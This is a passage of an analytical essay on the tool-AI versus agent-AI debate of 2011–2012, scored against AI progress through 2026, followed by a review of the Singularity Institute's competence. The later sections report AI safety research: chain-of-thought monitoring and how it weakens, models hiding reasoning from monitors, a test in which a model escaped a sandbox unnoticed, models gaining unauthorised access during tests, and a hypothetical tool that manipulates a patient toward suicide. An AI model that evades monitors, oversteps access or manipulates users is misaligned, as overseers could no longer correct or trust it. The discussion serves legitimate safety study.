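He also thought that Karnofsky's idea of copying human prediction would fall short. Computer scientists took about thirty years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, and to write a program that could do it. They succeeded by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing a better method than the planning ability people are born with. A machine that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, not just plug data into a formula.

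Some readers objected that this did not apply to Google Maps. That is true, but Karnofsky was proposing a tool-AGI that could cure diseases and help to solve Friendliness. The objection shows that modest tools are safe, which neither side had denied.

#### Users cannot check the answers

A tool is safer than an agent if a person can spot a bad plan, but Yudkowsky doubted that people often could. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, the user may have no way to work out how the protein will fold.

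People could still test the protein in a laboratory, as they would any new drug. Testing works for plans that people can try on a small scale, but it helps much less with a plan that changes the whole economy at once.

#### Informing the user can become manipulating the user

Yudkowsky argued that a tool AI could still cause harm if it were told to choose plans and explanations that people understand. He used an example by a Less Wrong reader, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool displays a report saying that the patient cannot recover and will soon die. The patient reads it, despairs and commits suicide. The report was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost.

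The problem comes from how the program scores reports. Suppose it compares two. One recommends a drug that costs $10,000 and has a 95% chance of working. The other is the false-sounding prediction that the patient will die, which comes true because the patient reads it. If the program selects for accuracy and low cost, the second report scores better on both. This can happen without anyone programming it to harm the patient, because it counts the patient's reaction among the consequences but its scoring gives no weight to the patient's life.

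Changing the scoring rule causes other problems. If the program scored reports only by how good the final outcome was, a false report could score highest because it led the user to do the right thing. If it scored them by how happy the user was, it might recommend drugs.

Viliam_Bur had raised the example in the Less Wrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* (2012), where another reader gave what is probably the best defence of Karnofsky. A tool would normally look for the best treatment first, ignoring the effect of the report, and then display whatever it found. A programmer would have to deliberately make the program search for a report with useful effects on the reader. Katja Grace made a similar point in *Superintelligence 16* (2014), her notes for a reading group. A program can search for a plan that would work if someone followed it, rather than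 for words that would get someone to follow it. Hiding how terrible a plan sounds would then not make the program more likely to choose it.

This defence deals with the cheap cure and fits what Karnofsky had written, but it doesn't solve the problem of summarising a plan for the user. A superhuman plan would have millions of consequences, and the software would have to select which ones to show. A simple, fixed display could leave out the one that matters. A more sophisticated display would need to work out what the user understands and cares about, and would then be selecting words for their effect on that user.

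Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) describes a subtler form of bias. Most plans go better if a very capable AI oversees them, so a tool would give high scores to plans in which people keep coming back to it for advice. Its users could come to depend on it even though it has no desire for that.

#### Much software already acts without asking

Karnofsky had said that every application he knew of worked essentially like Google Maps. Yudkowsky gave counterexamples. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice software that displays things to them, but most code runs out of sight, where waiting for a human wouldn't be worth the delay.

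Karnofsky's generalisation was wrong as a description of software. His weaker claim, that people could run most of these programs in an advisory mode, may still be right. But a trading program that waits for approval is useless for fast trading, so the ability to build a tool is poor evidence that people will build one.

#### Tool AI would need the same specialists

Karnofsky thought that a successful tool-AGI would make the institute's work irrelevant, and Tallinn had agreed that Friendliness research would probably not help much once such a machine existed. Yudkowsky firmly disagreed, arguing that the builders of a tool would still need a model of the world and ways to find the user within it and define what the user wants. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that someone who uses statistics to sell oranges could not use them to sell bananas. He would want mostly the same team for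 a tool, with less emphasis on the mathematics of self-modification if the tool would never rewrite itself.

That exception matters because self-modification was a large part of the institute's research. Yudkowsky made a good case that someone should specialise in the safety of AI designs, including tools. But he did not show that the institute's existing results would be useful to a team building a tool, or that its staff were the right specialists.

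### The argument over AIXI

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but its definition is exact. Yudkowsky had said that discussions with people from the institute led Hutter to realise that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

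Karnofsky asked what would happen if someone had a workable approximation of AIXI and used it as a tool. He proposed four steps:

1. Write a program that calculates AIXI's best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but has no means of carrying it out.
2. Examine the policy. If it looks destructive, adjust the program and run it again.
3. Carry out an acceptable policy by some other means.
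4. Repeat until the policies are reliably safe, and only then consider automating more of the process.

He thought that this would be better than developing a theory of Friendliness beforehand, because people could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that the first step was impossible with AIXI. AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, such as the next signal from a camera. The programs it uses to predict them might represent the world as atoms, as moving paperclips or as anything else, and nobody would know which. Its users could ask it to maximise some feature of the camera signal, but not to cure a disease, because nothing in the mathematics refers to diseases. He said that nobody had solved even a toy version of this problem, where the goal is to produce a certain moving pattern in a very simple simulated world.

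Printing the policy would be no easier, because AIXI's plans are sequences of raw outputs, and turning them into an explanation would require some knowledge of what people understand. Asking about a plan's effects raises the same difficulty. If one of two ways to rescue a grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection, a program that has no information that she values the music may not mention the loss. Listing every effect would not solve this, because the list would never end.

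Karnofsky answered that he was not recommending AIXI and had used it only because it was precise. He accepted that these problems sounded hard, but said ordinary developers seemed to solve them all the time. Google Maps works from limited data, and he would not understand its internal calculations, yet it makes good predictions about real roads and displays them on a map he understands. He argued that programmers had consistently found it faster and safer to build something, look at what it did and improve it than to prove beforehand that it would work, and he asked why AGI should be different.

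Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a favourite comparison and insists the future will resemble it. He pointed out that people do not get AI by making ordinary software more general. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily say why it recommended a particular film. He wanted his own AI to stay partly understandable to its programmers, and guessed that achieving this might be 30% of the total difficulty.

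Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team did have good ways to see why their system made its recommendations. He asked for detailed examples of existing algorithms for which the tool approach had not worked and developers had needed something closer to a proof. One reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. Developers in these fields take great care before they run anything important because failure would be so damaging. But the examples do not show that anyone had tried building, inspecting and improving such software and found that this approach could not work.

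Yudkowsky was right about AIXI, and Karnofsky did not really dispute it. Karnofsky had asked for the right kind of evidence on the wider question, but the examples he received did not provide it. His own evidence was also limited. Google Maps is easy to inspect because people designed it around roads, which they already understand.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, later tried to design a safer variant of AIXI. Their agent still pursues reward, but they designed its situation so that, after enough learning, it would have no incentive to seek power in the outside world. Their algorithm also requires far too much computation to run. The agent is closer to the boxed oracle that Karnofsky had distinguished from his tool, because it has a goal and its designers limit what it can gain by pursuing that goal.

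### Bostrom on accidental agents

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave tool AI its best-known treatment. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared it with three other types of AI, which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts in the world on its own, perhaps in pursuit of long-range goals. Bostrom thought the types differed in how people might try to control them, but not in what they could ultimately do, because each could more or less imitate the others. He also thought it was less obvious than it seemed which type was safest.

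Bostrom worried mainly that tools might become agents by accident. To solve very hard problems, a tool would need powerful internal processes for searching and planning. These processes could behave like an agent, and designers who hadn't meant to build one would not have taken the precautions they would take with an agent. He suggested that it might be safer to build an agent on purpose, because its designer would write down its goals and so at least know where to look for them.

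His examples came from programs that design things by trial and error. In one experiment, researchers used such a program to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. The circuit it found worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The program was searching, without any intent to cheat, for any circuit that met the test, and the researchers had not thought to rule out this kind.

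This is a stronger version of Tallinn's complaint about the prediction function, because it explains how the problem could arise. It is less convincing as a case for agents. The circuit met its test in an unexpected way, but it did not try to hide this from the researchers, and they could examine it before using it, as Karnofsky wanted people to do with a tool's plans. The argument also assumes that designers could write down an agent's goals clearly, which he thought they could not do.

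Yudkowsky had made a related argument years earlier, in a passage that Grace quotes. He wrote that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. A person who tells someone the time does not feel that any goal is involved, even though they have looked at a watch they bought for the purpose, using a skill they have been practising since infancy. On this view, the effort of finding an answer is easy to overlook because the answer is so short.

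### Gwern on why tools lose to agents

Even a perfectly safe tool is not much protection if nobody wants to use it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology and statistics, argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and more useful to the people who buy them.

The economic argument is that a tool needs a person to act on its advice, which slows it down. Suppose a machine takes one minute to make a decision and a person takes another to approve it. An infinitely fast machine would only halve the total time. If the machine took one second, the person would account for about 98% of the delay. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person, even if the result is somewhat worse in other ways.

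The human may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later the programs proposed the moves and people chose among them. Gwern writes that from about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Someone who approves a machine's decisions all day may similarly lose the skill needed to notice a bad one.

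Gwern also points out that people usually want results rather than advice. Drivers use Google Maps to get somewhere, and most would happily skip the driving. Engineers were already working on self-driving cars when Karnofsky assumed that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect the map to the car.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at, which examples to study and when to stop thinking. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, began by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It reached a superhuman level only after it played against itself and explored positions that the records did not contain. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to only report, as a tool does, so having more options cannot make it worse. He notes that the proof assumes the agent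 has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

Gwern uses "action" broadly here, to include a program's choice of which part of an image to examine. Karnofsky could accept nearly all of these actions. A program can choose its own training examples, or play millions of games against itself, and still wait for a person's approval before it sends an email or spends money. Evidence that such choices help a system learn therefore does not show that the system needs freedom to act in the world. The economic argument avoids this weakness because it concerns the actions that Karnofsky wanted to leave to people.

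Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, was more optimistic about alternatives. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Drexler argued that people would build many specialised AI services rather than one general agent, because nobody had a reason to make a single program that both translates languages and plays Go. He thought these services would be safer because each would only turn inputs into outputs, with no wider goals. His proposal keeps much of what made Karnofsky's tool attractive but drops the single, all-purpose prediction function that Tallinn distrusted.

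### How good an answer was it?

Karnofsky was right that a chance to read a plan and refuse it adds some safety. Yudkowsky accepted this in his first short response, in the *What exactly is the difference* discussion, writing that he did not mean to deny "the existence of a safety differential". He denied only that the mathematics of a safe tool was much easier than that of a safe agent. The chance to refuse helps most when users can understand the plan, so tool AI was a good answer for systems at or below roughly human level, but a much weaker one for the vastly superhuman machine that both sides had in mind.

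The charge of neglect was also fair, up to a point. Yudkowsky replied that tool AI was not an obvious idea. He noted that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not proposed it, and that the institute had not discussed other people's favourite solutions either. But Karnofsky had been putting the idea to the institute's representatives and supporters for a year, and the papers they sent him assumed that an AGI would be an agent. Muehlhauser read a draft of the 2012 post and agreed that the institute had not answered the point in clear writing. Although a charity can reasonably overlook one proposal among many, it is fair for a donor to want an answer before giving money.

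In 2011, predictions about whether people would choose to keep their machines as tools rested mostly on intuition. Karnofsky trusted developers to be careful, while Tallinn expected them to compete. Tallinn's side had the stronger case, and Gwern's examples from finance and chess gave it some evidence. Companies have since given their most capable models ways to act, and Karnofsky later backed away from Objection 2.

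Tool AI failed as a prediction, but that does not show that the institute's plan would have worked. If developers turn tools into agents because they are in a hurry, they are also unlikely to wait for a theory of Friendliness. Tallinn's best reply was that the institute's work made it more likely that people who cared about safety would build the first AGI. A donor could accept this claim about influencing developers without expecting the theory itself to succeed.

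## Has AI since 2012 come as tools or as agents?

Karnofsky, Tallinn and Yudkowsky disagreed about at least five things that people can now partly check. They were arguing about a vastly superhuman AGI, which nobody has built yet, so the scores below cover only AI development so far and could change.

| Question | Karnofsky | Tallinn or Yudkowsky | Better forecast so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would general AI first appear as a tool? | Yes | Probably not | Karnofsky until about 2023, Tallinn since |
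| Would developers wait until they were sure of its safety before letting it act? | Yes | No, because they would compete | Tallinn |
| Could people see how it reached its answers? | Yes, as with Google Maps | Only with great effort | Mostly Yudkowsky |
| Would other advances make early safety research irrelevant? | Yes, probably narrow AI | Possibly, but nobody should count on it | Karnofsky on the result, neither on the cause |
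| Would AI help to improve itself on the way to AGI? | Not as the main route | Yes, because it was the easiest route | Karnofsky until about 2025, now shifting to Tallinn |

### Chat models came first

The first AI systems that could handle almost any subject were large language models, neural networks that companies train to predict text. Early chat models answered a user's typed question with text, and nothing further happened unless the user acted on it. This was close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool and, like his pseudocode, relied on prediction.

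In 2023 a commenter in an online discussion of the 2012 post judged both sides fairly wrong, because single systems had become far more general than supporters of tool AI would have predicted, yet were hardly agents at all. This surprised the commenter, who had expected so much general ability to require agency. After rereading the post, though, the commenter thought Karnofsky had mostly argued that AI *need not* be an agent, which fitted the world of 2023 quite well. Another commenter thought AI was heading towards agents unless people coordinated to stop it, and promised to admit being very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

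Developers needed less time than that. They now put a model inside a program that gives it a task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next command. This closely resembles the "master" loop that Tallinn described in 2011. The main difference is that companies also train models for such loops by rewarding completed tasks, so the agency is partly in the model and not just in the program around it.

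METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task these systems can manage. It estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its original data, METR (2026) found that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon at about five hours for the leading model at the start of the year and about twelve for its successor, which came out two and a half months after it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were still reporting rapid progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and said that models' capabilities were getting harder to measure.

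The exact hours are uncertain. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method it tried for handling uncertainty in the human times. But it also found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours. Even five hours of skilled work is far more than answering one question.

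Tallinn's dilemma for Karnofsky fits this history well. He suspected that the "Google Maps AGI" was either a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial such as programming, or a full oracle that seemed safe because people had imagined it doing only narrow jobs. The chat models of 2023 had broad knowledge but were poor at long tasks, and they remained tools largely for that reason. As the models got better at programming, developers gave them computers to use.

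### Developers did not wait

Karnofsky had expected people to keep a powerful tool away from anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that companies increasingly release AI systems as agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy, although developers cannot yet guarantee that the systems will always behave as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests.

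Tallinn was clearly right on this question, but the check Karnofsky wanted survives in another form. Instead of having a person approve each plan, developers now typically have one AI model monitor another's actions and the text it writes as it plans, so that the monitor can stop it before it does harm. How well this works depends on how much the monitor can see.

### How much of the reasoning people can see

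Karnofsky assumed that developers would usually be able to see why their software recommended something, while Yudkowsky thought this would take a lot of work. Yudkowsky has mostly been right about neural networks. Their knowledge is stored in billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read these the way a programmer reads code.

But AI developers then had some luck that neither man had predicted. Models turned out to solve hard problems better if they first wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A monitor can read this text and may find a plan in it before the model acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a "new and fragile" opportunity and describes several ways to lose it:

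- More reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, could make its reasoning drift away from the human writing it learned from.
- Developers who reward reasoning that looks good may get text that no longer reflects how the model reaches its decisions.
- Training only the final answers to look good can have a similar effect, because the same parts of the network often produce both the answers and the reasoning.
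- Developers may use the text to find and fix training tasks on which models cheat. If they do this over many training runs, they may end up selecting for models whose cheating doesn't show.

By December 2026, AISI had evidence that the opportunity to monitor AI models was shrinking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from three of the tests.

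In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. In another, researchers told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

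For the third test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which that figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These tests measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show how often models would do it in ordinary use.

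Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. What they can do with written reasoning has grown faster, so the hardest tasks probably still require some reasoning that a monitor can read. AISI's result is less reassuring, because the rise from six minutes to 40 on its maths problems is nearly three doublings.

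A monitor also needs more than the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold, including that the monitor catches the harm. The monitor may miss it because it is too weak, because the model it monitors evades it, or because the two models collude.

Written reasoning shows people more of how a model reaches its answer than Yudkowsky's argument would have led them to expect, but it isn't what Karnofsky had in mind. The `report` function in Karnofsky's 2011 program would have summarised the calculation itself. A chain of thought is more text generated by the model, and it can omit parts of the calculation.

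### What made the early research irrelevant

Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, he expected people working with computers to surpass unaided humans before a computer could do so alone. Such a team, he said, could take up the institute's questions and very quickly find everything the institute had found and far more.

Friendliness theory did lose most of its relevance to how people build AI, because language models replaced the kind of system it was meant for, not because a team with narrow tools solved its problems. AI also has not yet overtaken people at some of the less technical parts of safety research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The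 models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the institute's work was similarly conceptual and hard to check, so the quick takeover by human-computer teams that Karnofsky described has not happened, though general models may yet bring it about.

### Self-improvement, with people still involved

Karnofsky's case against self-improvement depended on how he expected people to create a general intelligence. A program could learn chess by trial and error because its programmers could simulate the game perfectly. He thought that learning general intelligence this way would require a perfect simulation of the whole world, so people would have to understand intelligence and write the algorithm themselves. He also found it easy to imagine a machine that could cure every disease and design all-powerful weapons but could not improve its own method of prediction, since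 the human method had taken evolution millions of years of trial and error.

Tallinn thought developers would find it easier to use early versions of an AI to build later ones, "not unlike compilers are used to compile themselves". A compiler is a program that turns code into a form a machine can run, and programmers often use one version to produce the next.

Karnofsky was wrong about the need for a perfect simulation. Companies got general ability by training networks on huge amounts of human writing, without understanding intelligence as he expected they would need to. They then trained the networks by trial and error on tasks with answers a computer can check, especially maths and programming. As a result, AI became useful for AI research while it was still far from curing every disease. Karnofsky had found it easy to imagine these happening in the reverse order.

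He was more accurate about who would do the work of improving AI. For more than a decade after 2011, people designed each new generation of AI, and no program rewrote itself into a general intelligence. This has begun to change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the extra speed probably came from AI doing research and development.

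Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she read the public report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI's own research to be a plausible cause.

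This is still not a program improving its own source code alone. Karnofsky had agreed in 2011 that developers would build tools on the way to AGI and work alongside them, and had argued that this kind of progress did not need the institute's research. But Tallinn's compiler example describes it better. As the models do more of the research, it matters less that nobody has formally assigned them to rewrite themselves.

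### The case for building a tool on purpose

If competition turns tools into agents, people who want tools will have to design and defend them deliberately. The best-known attempt is by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now works on it at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities rather than flat assertions. Scientists could use it for research, including research on how to build more powerful AI safely. Developers could also use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

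The 2025 proposal contained no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, added a formal argument about the predictor at the centre of the system, which would work in three stages:

1. Software labels the training data so that a claim is not confused with a fact. If an author wrote X, the data record that the author wrote it. Whether X is true becomes a separate question. A passage in which someone begs not to die is then evidence about that person, not a way of speaking for the system to copy.
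2. The predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*. The target is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data. Training never rewards the predictor for anything that happens because of its answers.
3. Ordinary code decides whether to release an answer or carry out an action. It first asks the predictor how much more likely a given harm would be than if the system did nothing. If the increase is above a set limit, the system gives no answer.

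The safety argument is that dangerous predictors are rare and that training has no reason to look for them. A predictor that secretly worked towards a catastrophe would have to underestimate the danger again and again in a coordinated way. Bengio and his co-authors prove, under certain assumptions, that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by training score, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors at most a hundred times more common, the chance of getting one would be no more than one in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

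### What it shares with the 2012 idea

Both proposals separate prediction from action and have the machine work from a fixed body of data. They also share a weakness. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues grant that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal and feeding back the results, which is Tallinn's loop again. They want technical guardrails, security and laws to prevent this. Karnofsky had also ended up relying on security against reckless users.

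Karnofsky and Bengio expect different things from ordinary engineering. Karnofsky thought most software was already a tool and AGI would probably be one too. Bengio thinks the usual methods produce agents even when nobody asks for one, because a model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, and a model rewarded for pleasing people learns to influence them. He wants to change how models are trained, whereas Karnofsky wanted to replace only the last line of the program.

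Bengio can therefore say more about the prediction function, the part that Tallinn distrusted most. Karnofsky never specified his, and his program used it to find the highest-scoring action, whereas Bengio's predictor doesn't rank actions. Bengio's design also addresses the problem of a report that cures a disease cheaply by driving the patient to suicide. Training doesn't reward the predictor for making its forecasts come true, and users can ask what would happen in an imagined world where its answer affects nothing. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, the surrounding code chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect. Somebody still has to write good rules, so part of the old problem of specifying what people value returns, but it is easier to see in written rules.

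### Can it work, and would anyone use it?

Nobody has yet shown that the whole design can be built. Almost everything else in it depends on the labelling stage, for which Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no finished algorithm. They also assume that a predictor that learns to separate truth from assertion in science and mathematics will do the same in fields with few direct observations, which they say researchers must test.

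Karnofsky's list of ways a safety proof can fail helps show the theorem's limits. The theorem covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but not honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so if the data contain too little about some hazard, a perfectly honest predictor could let it through. The network might also hold beliefs it cannot express. Bengio and his co-authors accept that they have not fully solved this problem, but argue that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the system's explanations or in a pattern of costly errors.

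These gaps are serious, but the argument is more modest than the one Karnofsky criticized in 2012. It doesn't require anyone to specify human values in full and launch an all-powerful agent, relying on a proof. Researchers could build a weak version and compare its forecasts with what happens. That would give them some of the feedback he thought a Friendly AI project lacked.

Competition may be harder to deal with. The 2025 paper lists the pressures to build agents: companies want profits, governments want military advantage, and people easily convince themselves that whatever benefits them is safe. A Scientist AI that only answered questions would be at the same disadvantage as any other tool.

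The guardrail version is easier to sell because the check is automatic, so the agent does not have to wait for a person. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch and a Scientist AI that first forecasts the consequences. The paper adds independent verification and operational controls so that safety does not depend on the forecast alone. But a company would still be running an agent, and the Scientist AI would have to interpret the agent's plans well enough to detect what was wrong with them.

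## Was the Singularity Institute fit for its task, and did that verdict change?

A donor could reject all of Karnofsky's objections to the institute's ideas and still doubt that it was the right organisation to fund. Because the institute had no record of similar work to judge, Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to the general competence of its people. He knew that judging them might look mean-spirited, and he used only information the institute had made public. A Less Wrong reader posted the part of his 2012 post containing these complaints separately for discussion, under the title *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*.

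### Vague arguments and few endorsements

Karnofsky had read a very large share of the institute's public writing and found no clear answer to his three objections. Raising awareness of AI risk was one of the institute's main goals, so he took this as evidence against its competence.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) agreed that the arguments were often vague. He quoted a writer who had tried to describe Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson and ended up with very little, even after filling the gaps with his best guesses. Muehlhauser blamed a lack of money and people. He wrote that clear answers to hundreds of objections take a long time to write, and that the institute needed writers who were good enough to do the research but would accept charity pay and give up an academic career.

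Karnofsky also thought that claims this important, if the institute argued them well, should have won more impressive supporters. People had cited Peter Thiel and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as supporters, but after watching both speak at the Singularity Summit, he suspected they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from transparency and strong institutions.

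Muehlhauser mostly accepted this too, and said that as far as he knew the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. His best counterexample was the leading AI textbook, which had several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed work by Yudkowsky and others close to the institute. This is good evidence that experts took the problem seriously, but a donor could not read it as support for the organisation.

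### The demand for something impressive

Karnofsky believed that charities often fail because they get no feedback when they are doing badly. In his February 2011 interview with the institute's representatives, he asked for an achievement that many people had attempted and few had managed, suggesting patents, commercially viable products, or publications outside philosophy. The mission did not strictly require any of these, but he thought people with rare insight into intelligence should be able to produce them along the way. He also thought that trying would hold the staff to a standard other than their own intuitions.

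The representatives agreed about publications and said they were working on it. They were less sure about patents and products. They said that releasing ideas that would help anyone build an AGI could work directly against the institute's mission. Karnofsky replied that they could stick to harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation software. The representatives disagreed but were still discussing the question among themselves.

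Translation turned out to be a poor example of a harmless area. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. The institute's caution was therefore reasonable, but it left donors unable to tell whether the institute was withholding dangerous insights or had none.

The representatives also explained that they had changed direction a lot. Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but he dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky did not object to this but said that, as an outsider, he would wait for achievements.

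He was still waiting in 2012. By then the institute published a strategic plan and monthly updates, but he thought its goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser answered that developing products would distract the staff, and that people forecasting the next thirty years cannot get quick feedback. Muehlhauser also admitted that the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, had many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards for work on similar questions. That comparison supports Karnofsky's argument, because it shows that a group in this field could pass outside tests.

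### The belief in superior rationality

The institute's staff and supporters often wrote as if they were more rational than other people, and Karnofsky saw no good evidence that they were. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he pointed out that someone can write enjoyable and accurate essays about what makes a good basketball player without being good at basketball. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, prestigious awards or wealth.

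He thought this belief had practical drawbacks. People who attribute disagreement to their critics' poor reasoning have little incentive to improve their own arguments. They may hire mainly people who already agree with them, and they may trust an untested theory too much.

Muehlhauser replied that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable route. He thought the staff were more rational than most people but had often overestimated how rational they were, himself included. He also thought the institute's leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development" at many times. His point about success is a reasonable defence of an individual who is rational and poor. It works less well for an organisation that was setting up a group to teach rationality, since customers would want some sign that the teachers had benefited from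 it.

### Activities that seemed remote from the goal

Karnofsky could not see how the staff's daily work would lead to a Friendly AI. They published few papers for a group of their size and seemed to spend more time on Less Wrong posts and rationality training, while Yudkowsky was writing books for the general public.

Muehlhauser said this was deliberate, because a proper research team would need more money than the institute had and exceptional mathematicians who cared about AI risk. The institute had to attract both first, and it did so through the Singularity Summit, Less Wrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky. Karnofsky had anticipated part of this answer, writing that if spreading rationality was really the institute's core activity, it became even more important to test whether its staff had any special understanding of the subject.

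### The theft

The institute lost $118,803 to theft, equal to about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year. Karnofsky called this a major failure of hiring, financial controls or both. He also complained that the institute had never given a satisfactory public account of what happened.

Muehlhauser briefly explained the theft in his reply. Two former employees had taken the money. By May 2012 the institute had won court judgments for much of it. By July it had judgments against both people for the full amount and had recovered several thousand dollars. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both date the theft to 2009 in their main posts, though Muehlhauser had written 2010 in an earlier comment. 2009 is more likely, because the institute reported the loss in its figures for that year.

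Yudkowsky said that the board had discussed how many donors the news might put off, but had decided to report it anyway because it felt it owed donors honesty. He had also read that people who steal from charities typically go through several before one prosecutes. The decision to report was honest, but it does not excuse the board's financial controls. The institute already shared a chief financial officer with two other non-profits, at a cost of about $33,000 a year, and she had not raised the alarm. As of July 2012 it still had no independent audit, and Muehlhauser was hiring a bookkeeper to get the accounts ready for one.

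### Muehlhauser's reforms

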